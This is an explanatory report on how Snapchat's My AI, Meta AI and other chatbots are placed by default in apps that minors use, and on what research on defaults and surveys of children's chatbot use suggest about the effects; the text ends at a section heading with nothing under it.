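# Default placement of chatbots in apps used by minors, and what design codes require

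## What does it mean to place a chatbot by default in an app that minors use?

Default placement means putting a chatbot where people using an app will see it without having asked for it. A chatbot here is software that uses a language model to answer in ordinary language, by text or speech. Since 2023, Snap and Meta, whose apps many teenagers use every day, have added chatbots to ordinary accounts, including those of minors (people under 18, unless a law or study sets another age). Critics worry mainly that young people may become attached to the software and may tell it personal things that a company then keeps.

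A 14-year-old who opens Snapchat, Snap's messaging app, to answer a friend will find My AI at the top of the chat list, above everyone they know. My AI is a chatbot that runs on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The teenager never added it, but it looks like another contact and replies at once to anything from a homework question to an account of an argument at school. Social Media Today described how My AI "suddenly appeared" at the top of every user's feed in 2023, and wrote that people without a paid Snapchat+ subscription had no setting to remove it.

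A default is what happens if the user changes nothing. For a chatbot, the word can refer to availability (whether the feature works on the account), placement (where the app shows it, and whether anyone can move or remove it) or data (what the company processes before and after the first message). Much of the disagreement over whether such chatbots are "optional" comes from confusing these three meanings.

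### Availability, placement and data

Snap launched its chatbot, My AI, for Snapchat+ subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all UK users on 19 April, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). That decision closed a case that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had brought over the chatbot's risk assessment. British teenagers therefore needed a paid subscription to get My AI for the first seven weeks, and only a Snapchat account after that. Common Sense Media's *My AI*, an undated review by an American non-profit that rates technology for families, describes the bot as always on for all users, including teenagers, unless a parent restricts it.

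Snap could have left its chatbot off for minors until someone turned it on, since it sets other features differently for them. In November 2026 it began switching its Find Friends feature off by default for UK users under 18 (Chen, 2026, *Snapchat's Find Friends feature will be off by default for UK users*). Snap also states in a brochure on its safety work that location sharing and public profiles start at the strictest setting for teenagers.

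A chatbot's placement in an app is separate from its availability, as Snapchat's My AI shows. In *Expanding Our In-App Parental Tools* (2024), Snap announced that parents could stop My AI from responding to their teen. According to CNN, the teen can still message the bot, but it replies only with a note that it has been disabled. The parent can therefore turn off the chatbot's function without removing it from the teen's app. Snap has also tested a version in which My AI could disappear from the inbox of someone who never used it, although the person could still call it up at any time. That change makes the chatbot less prominent, meaning harder to notice and reach, without disabling it.

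When Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to its messaging app WhatsApp in 41 European countries in 2025, users could not disable the new button, as Computing's *Meta rolls out AI on WhatsApp in Europe and users cannot disable* reported. Meta called the feature optional. According to The Annapurna Express' *WhatsApp's irremovable AI feature draws criticism*, a summary of BBC reporting, the company compared the icon to fixed parts of the app such as Channels and Status and pointed out that nobody has to interact with it. That is a fair description of use, but it does not answer the complaint about placement, because a teenager who has decided never to talk to the assistant still sees it every time the app opens.

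A chatbot may be available by default and pinned to the top of the screen while its maker receives no conversation from a user who has not written to it. Meta AI in WhatsApp works roughly like this. The button is on for everyone, but Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, reports that the assistant's opening message tells users it can see only what they share with it directly and has no access to their private messages with other people. A teenager's chats with friends therefore stay out of the assistant's reach unless someone brings it into the chat.

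My AI's data transfer similarly starts when a user submits a query by text, image or voice note. Snap passes the query to OpenAI along with earlier queries, an indication of whether the user's stated age is between 13 and 17, and the user's city if they have given Snapchat access to their location. The ICO based this description on Snap's own account of the system. When users first interact with the bot, they see a just-in-time notice, a short message about the feature that appears at the moment of use.

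Even in the "off" state, Snap already has the teenager's age and location permission, because it asks for them to run the app as a whole. A 14-year-old may have allowed location access months earlier for an unrelated purpose, and that permission then applies from the first question to the chatbot. Once the conversation begins, the default changes, and Snap keeps My AI chats until the user deletes them and may use them to personalise advertising, according to *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, published in October 2026 by SOMI, a Dutch non-profit that is in dispute with the company. Common Sense Media gives the same account. A prominent position for the chatbot can therefore matter for privacy even if the position itself collects nothing, because one message is enough to change the default.

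These distinctions also help in reading a design code, a set of standards for how companies must design online services that children are likely to use. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code, has 15 standards, which the ICO issued under data protection law. A rule about how companies handle personal data in chats may not change where the chatbot appears on the screen, or vice versa.

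### Forms of placement

Snapchat's My AI is the standard example of a pinned contact, a chatbot that stays at the top of the user's conversation list even when other people have sent messages more recently. Better Internet for Kids' *ChatGPT now also on Snapchat*, a guide on a European Union website, notes that users can name the bot, change its avatar, send it photos and add it to groups. If one member adds My AI to a group chat, the others meet it there too, regardless of what they have done with the entry in their own list.

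Meta relies more on buttons and search. WhatsApp shows Meta AI as a blue ring on its start page, and heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* reports that users cannot remove it, although they can block the assistant inside individual and group chats with a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. In Meta's other apps, the search bar mixes ordinary suggestions with AI ones, which are marked with a coloured logo, and tapping an AI suggestion opens a chat with the assistant, according to Android Authority. A teenager searching for a band or a classmate is one tap from a conversation with the chatbot and may start it almost by accident, whereas opening a chatbot from a chat list is deliberate.

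Prompts go further because they appear without the user looking for the chatbot. Android Authority found cards between posts in the feed that nudged people to try Meta AI, and small footers under posts that offered to explain the post's subject. Ortutay (2024), in *Meta AI can answer search queries and recommend a cocktail bar*, had already described the assistant "eagerly offering tidbits of information" in people's feeds, with varying accuracy and no real way to turn it off. A notification is a stronger prompt because it can reach a teenager who isn't using the app.

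An app can also suggest a chatbot as a contact, just as it suggests people the user may know. This approach suits AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personas, better than general assistants. Meta has offered both a general assistant, Meta AI, and a large number of AI characters. A suggested chatbot requires slightly more from the user than a pinned one, because the user must at least accept the suggestion.

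Some assistants are built into the device, such as Gemini on Android phones, so a child may have one before installing any apps. A button or a spoken phrase opens it. The adult who sets up the phone often makes the relevant choices, perhaps without thinking of them as choices about a chatbot.

By contrast, a teenager has to have heard of a separate app such as ChatGPT, look for it and open it on purpose. Defaults still apply after that. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that in August 2026 OpenAI began trying to enrol all young users automatically in a stricter teen mode. That default changes how the chatbot behaves towards someone who has already sought it out, but it doesn't affect who comes across it.

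Meta AI is part of Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Meta also offers it as a standalone app, as Built In's *How to Turn Off Meta AI (As Much As Possible)* points out. Comparing the two is useful in principle because the assistant is much the same in both, but a simple count of users on each side would not isolate the effect of placement, since people who download the standalone app are likely to be keener on chatbots to begin with.

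### Where the chatbots stood in late 2026

Sources disagree about whether a teenager can remove My AI without a Snapchat+ subscription. Common Sense Media and Social Media Today both wrote that removal required one. Techpoint Africa wrote that ordinary users can unpin the bot or clear it from the chat feed, but only subscribers can remove it permanently. fone.tips, a how-to site and a weaker source, also says that unpinning works on every account, and cites Snapchat's support page. Snap probably loosened the rule after the stricter descriptions were written, but several of these pages are undated. The writers may also mean different things by "remove". Unpinning a chat lets it sink down the list, and clearing it hides it until the user next writes to the bot.

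Meta restricts teenagers' access to AI characters but keeps its assistant available to them. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Meta planned to let parents turn off their teen's one-on-one chats with AI characters, while the assistant would "remain available". According to its current help page for parents, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, on Instagram and Messenger users under 18 can now chat only with Meta AI, and Meta has removed the entry points to AI Studio, its platform for characters. The page doesn't describe where the assistant appears on the screen or any way for a parent or teenager to remove it.

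Parents who set up the teen controls that Meta released for WhatsApp in September 2026 can choose between a default "13+" setting for Meta AI and a stricter one that narrows what it will discuss, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp officially launches parental controls for teens* (2026). Both settings leave the chatbot available. For pre-teens, WhatsApp announced parent-managed accounts in March 2026 that are limited to messaging and calling. That limit ought to exclude Meta AI, but WhatsApp did not mention the assistant by name in the announcement.

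The table shows the situation for minors in late 2026. Its entries are based on the companies' own statements where these settle the point, and on named observers where they don't. "Not established" marks points that remain open.

| Service and chatbot | Shown by default? | Removable, and by whom? | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat: My AI | Yes, in the chat feed (SOMI, October 2026) | Not established for free accounts, where reports conflict. Parents can stop its replies (Snap, January 2024) | 13 for the app (Snap) |
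| WhatsApp: Meta AI | Available to teens (WABetaInfo, September 2026). Button shown to users generally in 2025 (heise online); current position for minors not established | Not in 2025 (heise online). Not established for late 2026 | Not established for the chatbot |
| Instagram: Meta AI | Available to under-18s (Meta). Position not established | Not established for minors. Users in general can mute or delete the chat, not disable the assistant (Built In, undated) | Not established for the chatbot |
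| Messenger: Meta AI | Available to under-18s (Meta). Position not established | Not established | Not established for the chatbot |
| Android phones: Gemini | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The gaps mostly concern position and removal. On one help page, Meta tells parents in some detail which subjects its assistant will avoid with a teenager, but not where the assistant appears.

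### When an assistant serves as a companion

A companion bot is a chatbot that its maker designed for friendship, emotional support or romance, or that many people use for those things. The definition has to cover use as well as design because a general assistant can serve the same purposes. A teenager can ask one to explain photosynthesis and then complain to it about a friend without switching modes, and it will respond in the same window and tone.

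Several features of My AI make it seem more like a companion. Users can customise its personality, and Snap stores summaries of earlier conversations, called Memories, so that the bot can recall facts about them. Common Sense Media found that My AI describes itself as a virtual friend, has a profile like any other user's and is quick to agree with people. Its place in the list of friends adds to this impression, because that is where teenagers go to talk to friends. A search tool on a separate website could use the same model and give a much weaker impression of company.

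Meta's assistant has no comparable persona, and Meta has trained it not to engage with teenagers on romance, suicide or eating disorders and to point to help resources where appropriate. These limits are real, but teenagers can still confide in the assistant about many ordinary problems. Among the topics that parents may see in their teen's activity, Meta lists friendships, relationship struggles and self-identity, and one of its sample questions comes from a teenager who wants to help a friend having trouble with his siblings. The company also suggests that parents ask whether their child has ever taken something to an AI because it felt easier than asking a real person, so it evidently expects some teenagers to use the assistant this way. Even with the characters removed, a lonely 14-year-old may find the assistant an adequate substitute.

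Parasocial attachment is a one-sided emotional bond with a figure that cannot return it. Researchers first used the word "parasocial" to describe television audiences who felt they knew the performers. The one-sidedness is harder to notice with a chatbot than with a television performer, because the chatbot responds to users about their own lives. Common Sense Media warns that young users "could develop a parasocial relationship" with My AI. This is a reviewer's judgement of risk based on how the product behaves, and it does not measure how many teenagers form such a bond.

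Self-disclosure means sharing personal information, such as a health worry or the details of a quarrel at home. It often accompanies attachment, but either can occur without the other. A teenager might ask My AI about a rash without feeling attached to the chatbot, or grow attached by joking with it every evening while revealing very little about themselves.

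## How strongly do defaults and prominent positions change what people do?

A teenager has to open a chatbot before growing attached to it or confiding in it, so both risks depend first on whether default placement leads teenagers to use chatbots. The best evidence on this comes from older research on pension plans, search engines and web pages, in which economists and psychologists measured how people respond when someone else has made the first choice for them. They often observe a default effect, in which people keep a preset option more often than they would have chosen it if it were not preset.

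### Why people keep a preset

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three mechanisms, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that keeping the preset takes less effort than changing it. People who want to change it have to find the setting, work out the alternatives and pick one, rather than just check that the preset is good enough. Designers can make changing it easier or harder. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

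Endorsement means that people read the preset as a recommendation from whoever chose it, and defaults work less well on people who distrust that person or company. A teenager who finds My AI above their friends in Snapchat might conclude that the bot is useful, or that Snap is pushing it for its own reasons. In the second case, the placement would probably influence them less.

Endowment means that people judge the alternatives against a preset they have come to regard as theirs or as normal. Changing it then feels partly like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Even an arbitrary "status quo" label can make a policy option more attractive.

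To find out which mechanism matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each mechanism was likely to be involved in 58 sets of results on defaults. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or more endowment. Ease made no measurable difference, but the experiments had hardly varied how hard it was to leave the preset, so an effect would have been difficult to detect. Research on food suggests that ease does matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a review of healthy-eating studies in which making healthy food easier to reach worked better than labels or attractive graphics.

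For chatbots, ease is probably the mechanism that companies control most directly, because they decide whether users can remove the bot with one tap, only with a paid subscription, or not at all.

### Automatic enrolment in a pension plan

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a workplace pension account into which employees pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to apply by form or phone and choose a contribution rate and investments. From then on, the company automatically enrolled all new employees at 3% of pay in a low-risk money market fund unless they declined. Anyone could change the rate or fund at any time.

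Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Of those who had to sign up themselves, 37% had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those the company had enrolled. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, which could have explained part of the difference, but a separate comparison suggested that this had almost no effect.

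Among participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3%, the default rate, which only about one in ten of the other participants had chosen. Some of these people would have joined anyway and contributed more. Madrian and Shea calculated that the default moved about 12% of the new employees to 3% from another rate they would have chosen themselves. The default therefore increased the number of savers but reduced how much some of them saved.

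The authors attribute this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice, which correspond roughly to ease and endorsement. Automatic enrolment had the largest effects on groups that had rarely joined before, including younger and lower-paid employees. Participation ranged from 25% to 60% across age groups under the old rules, and from 74% to 90% under automatic enrolment.

This is a before-and-after comparison at one employer, where almost 78% of the staff were women, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, a difference of 49 percentage points between otherwise similar groups is hard to attribute to anything other than the default. A pension is also close to the ideal case for a default, because most people think they ought to save, find the choice tedious and lose little by delaying it another month.

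### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for experiments that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version, and found 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). A standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary, and by convention a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the studies where people made a yes-or-no choice, presetting an option raised the share who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

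This average is a poor guide to any single case. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed that the default backfired. Jachimowicz and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. The authors speculate that this may be because people hold firmer views about the environment. These differences explained only a small part of the variation.

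Decision time may also matter. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that the default had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. If this holds for apps, defaults should be fairly strong there, since few teenagers spend long on a settings page.

### How much survives the correction for publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none, so the average of published results tends to be too high. In 2022 researchers argued about this problem in studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults, reminders and clearer labels are all nudges.

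A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, covering 447 effects from 212 publications, put the average effect of a nudge at d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and put the average at d = 0.04. Their method combines many statistical models, giving more weight to those that fit the data best. Some of the models estimate how likely a result was to be published, and others check whether small, imprecise studies report suspiciously large effects.

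Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into three categories. Defaults belong to "structure", which also includes changes to the effort an option requires and to the range of options. This category had the largest uncorrected effect, 0.58. After correction, the effect fell to 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43, and the data were about equally consistent with an average effect and with none. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the odds moved to about three to one in favour of an effect. For the other two categories, information and assistance, they found evidence against any average effect.

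None of the replies gives a corrected figure for defaults alone. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also corrected the overall average to close to zero, but they named defaults as one of the few exceptions where they would still expect large and consistent effects. They cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which includes two studies where defaults backfired and ten with null results, so "consistent" seems too strong.

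The claim that defaults have a large effect is easier to defend. Both teams used trim-and-fill, which estimates missing results from lopsided patterns in the published ones. It cut the average effect of nudges in general from 0.43 to 0.08, but raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80, because the studies that seemed to be missing had larger effects. The research on defaults therefore doesn't show the pattern that lowered the general average. However, trim-and-fill is cruder than the method Maier and colleagues used, and Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about their own bias checks when results vary this much. The default effect would very likely remain after a stricter correction, but the 0.68 figure has not yet been tested with the method that shrank the average for the whole structure category.

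Several critics have since questioned whether the corrected average means much. The research blog Data Colada objected that the average pools interventions with nothing in common. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero result to an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, the many published positive results imply many unpublished negative ones. If most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones, the published record could look the same with hardly any results missing. Using only results in the expected direction, this reanalysis estimates a corrected average of 0.37, with a wide margin of error.

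Maier and colleagues write in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that they never meant that all nudges fail, and that with hindsight they would have put "overall" in their title. They also estimate that only about a fifth of the nudges in the academic literature have a true effect above 0.3, which is a reason for caution in applying figures from pension studies to apps.

### What happened when people changed their search engine

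The closest digital evidence on defaults concerns Google and Bing. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults who searched the web on a desktop or laptop, and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used for the next two months. They then randomly assigned participants to different treatments. The final sample had 1,461 people, nearly all of whom used Google at the start.

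One group simply had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing. The intervention removed most of the effort of switching and made people think about the choice, so far more should have switched if effort and inattention were all that kept them on Google.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Two weeks later, without further intervention, 60% of those who had switched were still using Bing, and after two months 46% were. When the researchers asked a sample of the people still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

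A longer treatment separates the effect of experience from that of inertia. People received money to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose between Bing and Google, so inertia could not keep them on Bing. Of those who had taken the money and switched, 33% chose Bing. Many reported that it was better than they had expected or that they had got used to it. Compared with the 1.2% who chose Bing without having tried it, this suggests that much of a default's effect can come from determining which product people get to know. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google benefits from being the default mainly because its users never try the alternative.

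That finding is more relevant to chatbots than the pension study. A teenager who would never have downloaded a chatbot may try the one in Snapchat, find it better than expected and keep using it. But Google users were switching between two products that do the same job, and they were going to search the web anyway. Teenagers who open Snapchat to see what their friends are doing may have no use for a chatbot. The experiment also excluded anyone under 18 and phones, where the authors think changing a default could be harder.

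### Position in a list

Prominence differs from a default because a prominent item can attract attention without being preselected. Search results are a good place to measure the effect of prominence, since a researcher can move a link up or down without changing its content.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of position with a browser extension that randomly rearranged results during people's ordinary searches. The study gathered about 57,000 queries from more than 80 people over five months. When the extension swapped Google's first and second results, the link that had been first lost 42% of its clicks. When it swapped the first and third, that link lost more than half. In searches where advertisements or shopping boxes appeared, the combined effect of demoting the link and adding those boxes was a 66% loss of clicks.

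The random rearrangement is strong evidence that position itself caused the change, at least among these participants. People may not look far down the page, or they may treat a high position as an endorsement because they trust the search engine to put the best answer first. Either explanation could apply to a chatbot at the top of a chat list.

The size of the effect in search is harder to apply to chatbot placement. Someone who has typed a query intends to click on something, so moving a result mostly shifts clicks from one result to another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that position mattered more for queries with many candidate results. A teenager looking for a particular friend in a chat list already knows what to tap, and may ignore My AI the way people ignore advertisements. By that reasoning, Meta's AI suggestions in the search bar could have more influence than a pinned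 contact, because people see them while still deciding what to look for.

### When a company wants users to leave the default

Regulators who rely on protective defaults for minors need those settings to stay in place. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), for instance, include more private accounts for minors as one way to reduce unwanted contact. The pension study suggests that such defaults could work, but the employer in that study wanted its staff to stay in the plan. An app company may prefer that teenagers share more, and it controls the screen where they choose their settings.

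Allcott and colleagues' experiment shows that small payments can move people off a default. Paying Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought Bing's share among them to 31%, and paying $10 brought it to 64%. If Snap or Meta had a reason to move users off a default, they wouldn't need to pay them. They could make a feature conditional on changing a setting, or repeat a prompt until the user gives in. Under that kind of pressure, users may give up within days a default they would otherwise have kept for years.

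The ICO's children's code has separate requirements for default settings and for nudges, which implies that high-privacy defaults could fail if services were free to nudge users into changing them. In its impact assessment for the *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020), the ICO counts the cost to companies of resetting their services to high privacy by default, and also the cost of redesigning features that nudge users, including children, to hand over data or weaken their settings.

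What users already want also affects whether a default works. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether it favours something the person already wanted, and that telling people about the nudge makes little difference. Snapchat's Find Friends setting, which recommends accounts to add as friends, is now off by default for British teenagers. The finding suggests that this default could work well if most of them don't much want the recommendations. A default time limit seems less likely to work, especially if teenagers can dismiss it with one tap, because it interrupts something they have chosen to do.

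Applying these findings to minors is an inference from adults. Madrian and Shea studied employees, and Allcott and colleagues excluded anyone under 18. The larger effect on younger employees hints that defaults may be at least as strong for teenagers, but those employees had salaries and were deciding about retirement savings.

### From seeing a chatbot to using it

Keeping a preset requires no action, but using a pinned chatbot does. An employee who forgets about the pension plan keeps saving, and a person who forgets that Bing is now the default keeps using it for every search, but a teenager who forgets about My AI isn't using it. The 86% and 46% figures therefore don't estimate how many teenagers will start using a chatbot because it is pinned.

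The default effect predicts that most teenagers will leave the chatbot where the company put it. It also predicts that most of those who have written to it will leave their data settings alone, so Snap will keep their chats until they delete them.

Use depends on whether a teenager notices the chatbot, tries it by sending a first message, and returns to it after the novelty wears off. Placement could affect each of these steps by a different amount. The invented figures below compare 1,000 teenagers who have a chatbot pinned above their chats with 1,000 similar teenagers who have the same chatbot in a menu.

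| Step (invented figures) | Pinned | In a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the chatbot | 900 | 300 |
| Try it | 360 (40% of those who notice) | 150 (50%) |
| Return every week | 90 (25% of those who try) | 60 (40%) |

In this example, pinning the chatbot triples the number of teenagers who notice it, but multiplies the number who try it by only 2.4 and the number who use it weekly by 1.5. The effect shrinks because teenagers who look for the chatbot in a menu are already keener, while pinning also attracts mildly curious ones who soon lose interest.

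The gap between the pinned and menu versions does not have to narrow. If curious teenagers discover an unexpected use for the chatbot, as some Google users did with Bing, and return at the same 40% rate as the keen ones, the pinned version would have 144 weekly users, 2.4 times as many as the menu version.

The experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues is relevant to the first step and part of the second, since a person who clicks a link must have seen it and thought it worth opening. The search-default experiment is more relevant to returning, especially the 33% who chose Bing after two weeks of use, because they had to actively choose a search engine. That figure is probably too high for a chatbot, since they had used Bing almost exclusively for those two weeks, while someone trying a chatbot may have sent it only one message out of curiosity. Evidence from pensions bears only indirectly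 on the three steps. It helps explain why the chatbot is still at the top of the screen months later, where someone who ignored it at first may notice it, or someone who tried it once may be reminded of it.

The apparent effect of placement can therefore depend on the measure. In the first version of the example, a survey of the same teenagers would show 2.4 times as many had ever used the chatbot when it was pinned, and 1.5 times as many used it weekly.

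## Has default placement led young people to use chatbots?

In 2023, British children were about twice as likely to use My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, as to use ChatGPT. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, ran a survey some months after Snap had given My AI to every user. Ofcom's *Gen Z driving early adoption of Gen AI, our latest research shows* reports that 51% of internet users aged 7 to 17 used My AI. *How Young People Are Using AI*, AI for Education's summary of the same research, gives ChatGPT's share as 24%. Among people aged 16 and over, ChatGPT was the most used.

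The figures for girls are the best evidence that My AI reached children who weren't looking for a chatbot. Only 14% of girls aged 7 to 17 used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of boys, but 75% of teenage girls used My AI. Even if all the girls who used ChatGPT were teenagers, they would be less than a third of teenage girls, so more than four in ten teenage girls must have used My AI without using ChatGPT.

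The My AI figures may be too high, though. Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025) reports a separate survey for the same year in which 46% of online children aged 8 to 17 said they had used AI tools of any kind. Oddly, that is lower than the share the other survey found using My AI alone. A question that names My AI probably reminds children of something they wouldn't otherwise count as AI.

Snapchat's reach raises a similar doubt. By late 2025, use of the app had risen to about 50% of British children aged 8 to 17, according to Ofcom data in Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 8-17-Year-Olds Recalled Use of Services in United Kingdom*. Unless Snapchat was much more popular in 2023, the survey result can only be right if nearly every child on the app had used My AI. That is possible, since the feature was new and appeared at the top of the screen, but some children may have been thinking of Snapchat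 in general when they answered.

### How use has changed since 2023

The share of 8 to 17-year-olds who had used AI rose from 46% in 2023 to 50% in 2024 in Ofcom's yearly tracking survey, and to 56% in its *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (May 2026). Among 16 and 17-year-olds it was 66%. The increase in 2024 came mainly from children aged 13 to 15, and users were more likely than a year earlier to say they used AI to learn or for school.

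Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gave a much higher figure on 24 November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), and 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81%, but only for ages 11 to 17. It gives 64% for adults and reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily.

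The 56% figure from May and the 81% figure from November come from surveys with different questions and samples, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth over six months. If Telecompaper reported the age range correctly, the higher figure leaves out the youngest children, who tend to use AI least. Both surveys show that chatbots are now ordinary for British teenagers, whatever app they find them in.

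American figures are similar. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, found that 64% used chatbots. About three in ten of all the teenagers surveyed used them every day, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly.

### Built-in chatbots and those that children seek out

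ChatGPT has since overtaken My AI. In a 2025 survey of 9 to 17-year-olds by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, ChatGPT came first at 43%, followed by Google's Gemini at 32% and My AI at 31%, according to Neowin's *Children are forming emotional bonds with AI chatbots, report says*. My AI's fall from 51% to 31% is hard to take literally, because a child who had tried it in 2023 had still tried it in 2025. Different questions, different samples or forgetting must account for some of the fall. The change in order is more reliable, since the children in each survey answered questions about both chatbots.

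The gap is far wider in Australia. For *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 on behalf of eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Seven in ten had used ChatGPT, while 14% had used Meta AI and about 10% had used My AI. Only 8% had tried an app sold as a companion, most often Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities.

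| Children surveyed | ChatGPT | My AI | Meta AI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 7 to 17, 2023 (Ofcom; AI for Education) | 24% | 51% | Not given | Not given |
| UK, 9 to 17, 2025 (Neowin) | 43% | 31% | Not given | Not given |
| US, 13 to 17, autumn 2025 (Faverio and Sidoti) | 59% | Not asked | 20% | 9% |
| Australia, 10 to 17, early 2026 (Herbert and colleagues) | 70% | About 10% | 14% | 5% |

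The American survey suggests that default placement often does not lead to use. About six in ten teenagers used Instagram, and 20% reported using Meta AI, the assistant Meta built into the app. Even if all the Meta AI users were on Instagram, they would make up only about a third of its teenage users. The true share could be higher if some teenagers tapped an AI suggestion in the search bar without realising it came from Meta AI.

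Ethnic groups with more Instagram users also had more Meta AI users, but this is weak evidence that seeing the assistant in Instagram leads teenagers to use it, because Gemini, which is not in Instagram, had nearly the same pattern. Among Black, Hispanic and White teenagers respectively, 82%, 69% and 55% used Instagram, 32%, 23% and 15% used Meta AI, and 32%, 26% and 17% used Gemini.

Differences by age, however, suggest that a teenager's general interest in chatbots matters more for Meta AI use than whether the teenager is on Instagram. Instagram use was 1.7 times as high at ages 15 to 17 as at ages 13 and 14 (75% against 44%). Meta AI use was only 1.3 times as high (22% against 17%), about the same ratio as for ChatGPT. But these are group averages, and Meta AI is also in WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook.

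Children who try a built-in chatbot also seem less likely to keep using it. In the Australian survey, 56% of children had used ChatGPT in the past four weeks, or eight in ten of those who had ever used it. For My AI and Meta AI, the proportion was about half or a little less. This may be because placement attracts mildly curious children who soon lose interest. But Australia barred under-16s from having Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook accounts in December 2025, so some of these children had probably lost access to the app and its chatbot. ChatGPT is also the exception among chatbots, since the proportion for Gemini and Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, was only 55% to 60%.

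Some built-in AI is very popular. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026* (2026) reports that British 8 to 17-year-olds use voice assistants, such as Alexa and Siri, and AI in search engines more often than other kinds of AI. In this age group, 69% use voice assistants every week and 39% use them every day. Unlike a chatbot pinned above a list of friends, these tools help with something the child is already doing, such as playing a song or looking up a fact. Counting a search summary as "use" can also overstate how many children choose to use AI, because the summary appears whether or not they wanted it.

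Every figure here for a named chatbot depends on children knowing which one they used, and it is doubtful that they did. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives 2026* (2026), an interview study, describes children using ChatGPT, Gemini and the assistants inside other platforms, and Ofcom reports that many children didn't seem to distinguish between AI tools. The surveys may undercount Meta AI in particular, since it appears inside apps with better-known names.

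### How many use chatbots for company

Roughly one child in ten uses a chatbot for company, but the figure depends on the wording of the question. Children of the Digital Age reports that in Ofcom's November 2026 research, 9% of the children who used chatbots did so for company or to have someone to talk to, while 53% used them for schoolwork. In May, Ofcom had reported that 11% of all 8 to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Internet Matters' *Me, Myself and AI* (2025) found that 12% of child users talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with.

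Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers in the United States have had emotional support from a chatbot. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports from the same research that 16% use AI for casual conversation. Far more teenagers use it to find information (57%) or for schoolwork (54%).

The Australian answers depended heavily on wording. About 5% of users said they had turned to AI for company or to feel less lonely, but 17% had used it to "hang out" or chat about their interests. Evidently, many children who like chatting to a bot wouldn't call themselves lonely, especially in a survey that reached them through a parent.

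Herbert and colleagues also asked which chatbots children had used for personal purposes, a broad category that covers health advice, talking about feelings, role play and just chatting. Among children who used ChatGPT, 49% had used it this way, compared with 28% for Meta AI and 26% for My AI. Given how many children used each chatbot, this means about 34% of all the children surveyed had used ChatGPT for something personal, compared with about 4% for Meta AI and 3% for My AI.

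This counts somewhat against the view that a chatbot becomes a confidant because it appears among a teenager's friends. Heavier use probably explains part of the difference, because a child who asks ChatGPT for help several times a week has more chances to bring up a personal problem. Even so, a rule that dealt only with pinned chatbots would not cover most of the personal use in this survey.

### What the age shares in the Snap case suggest

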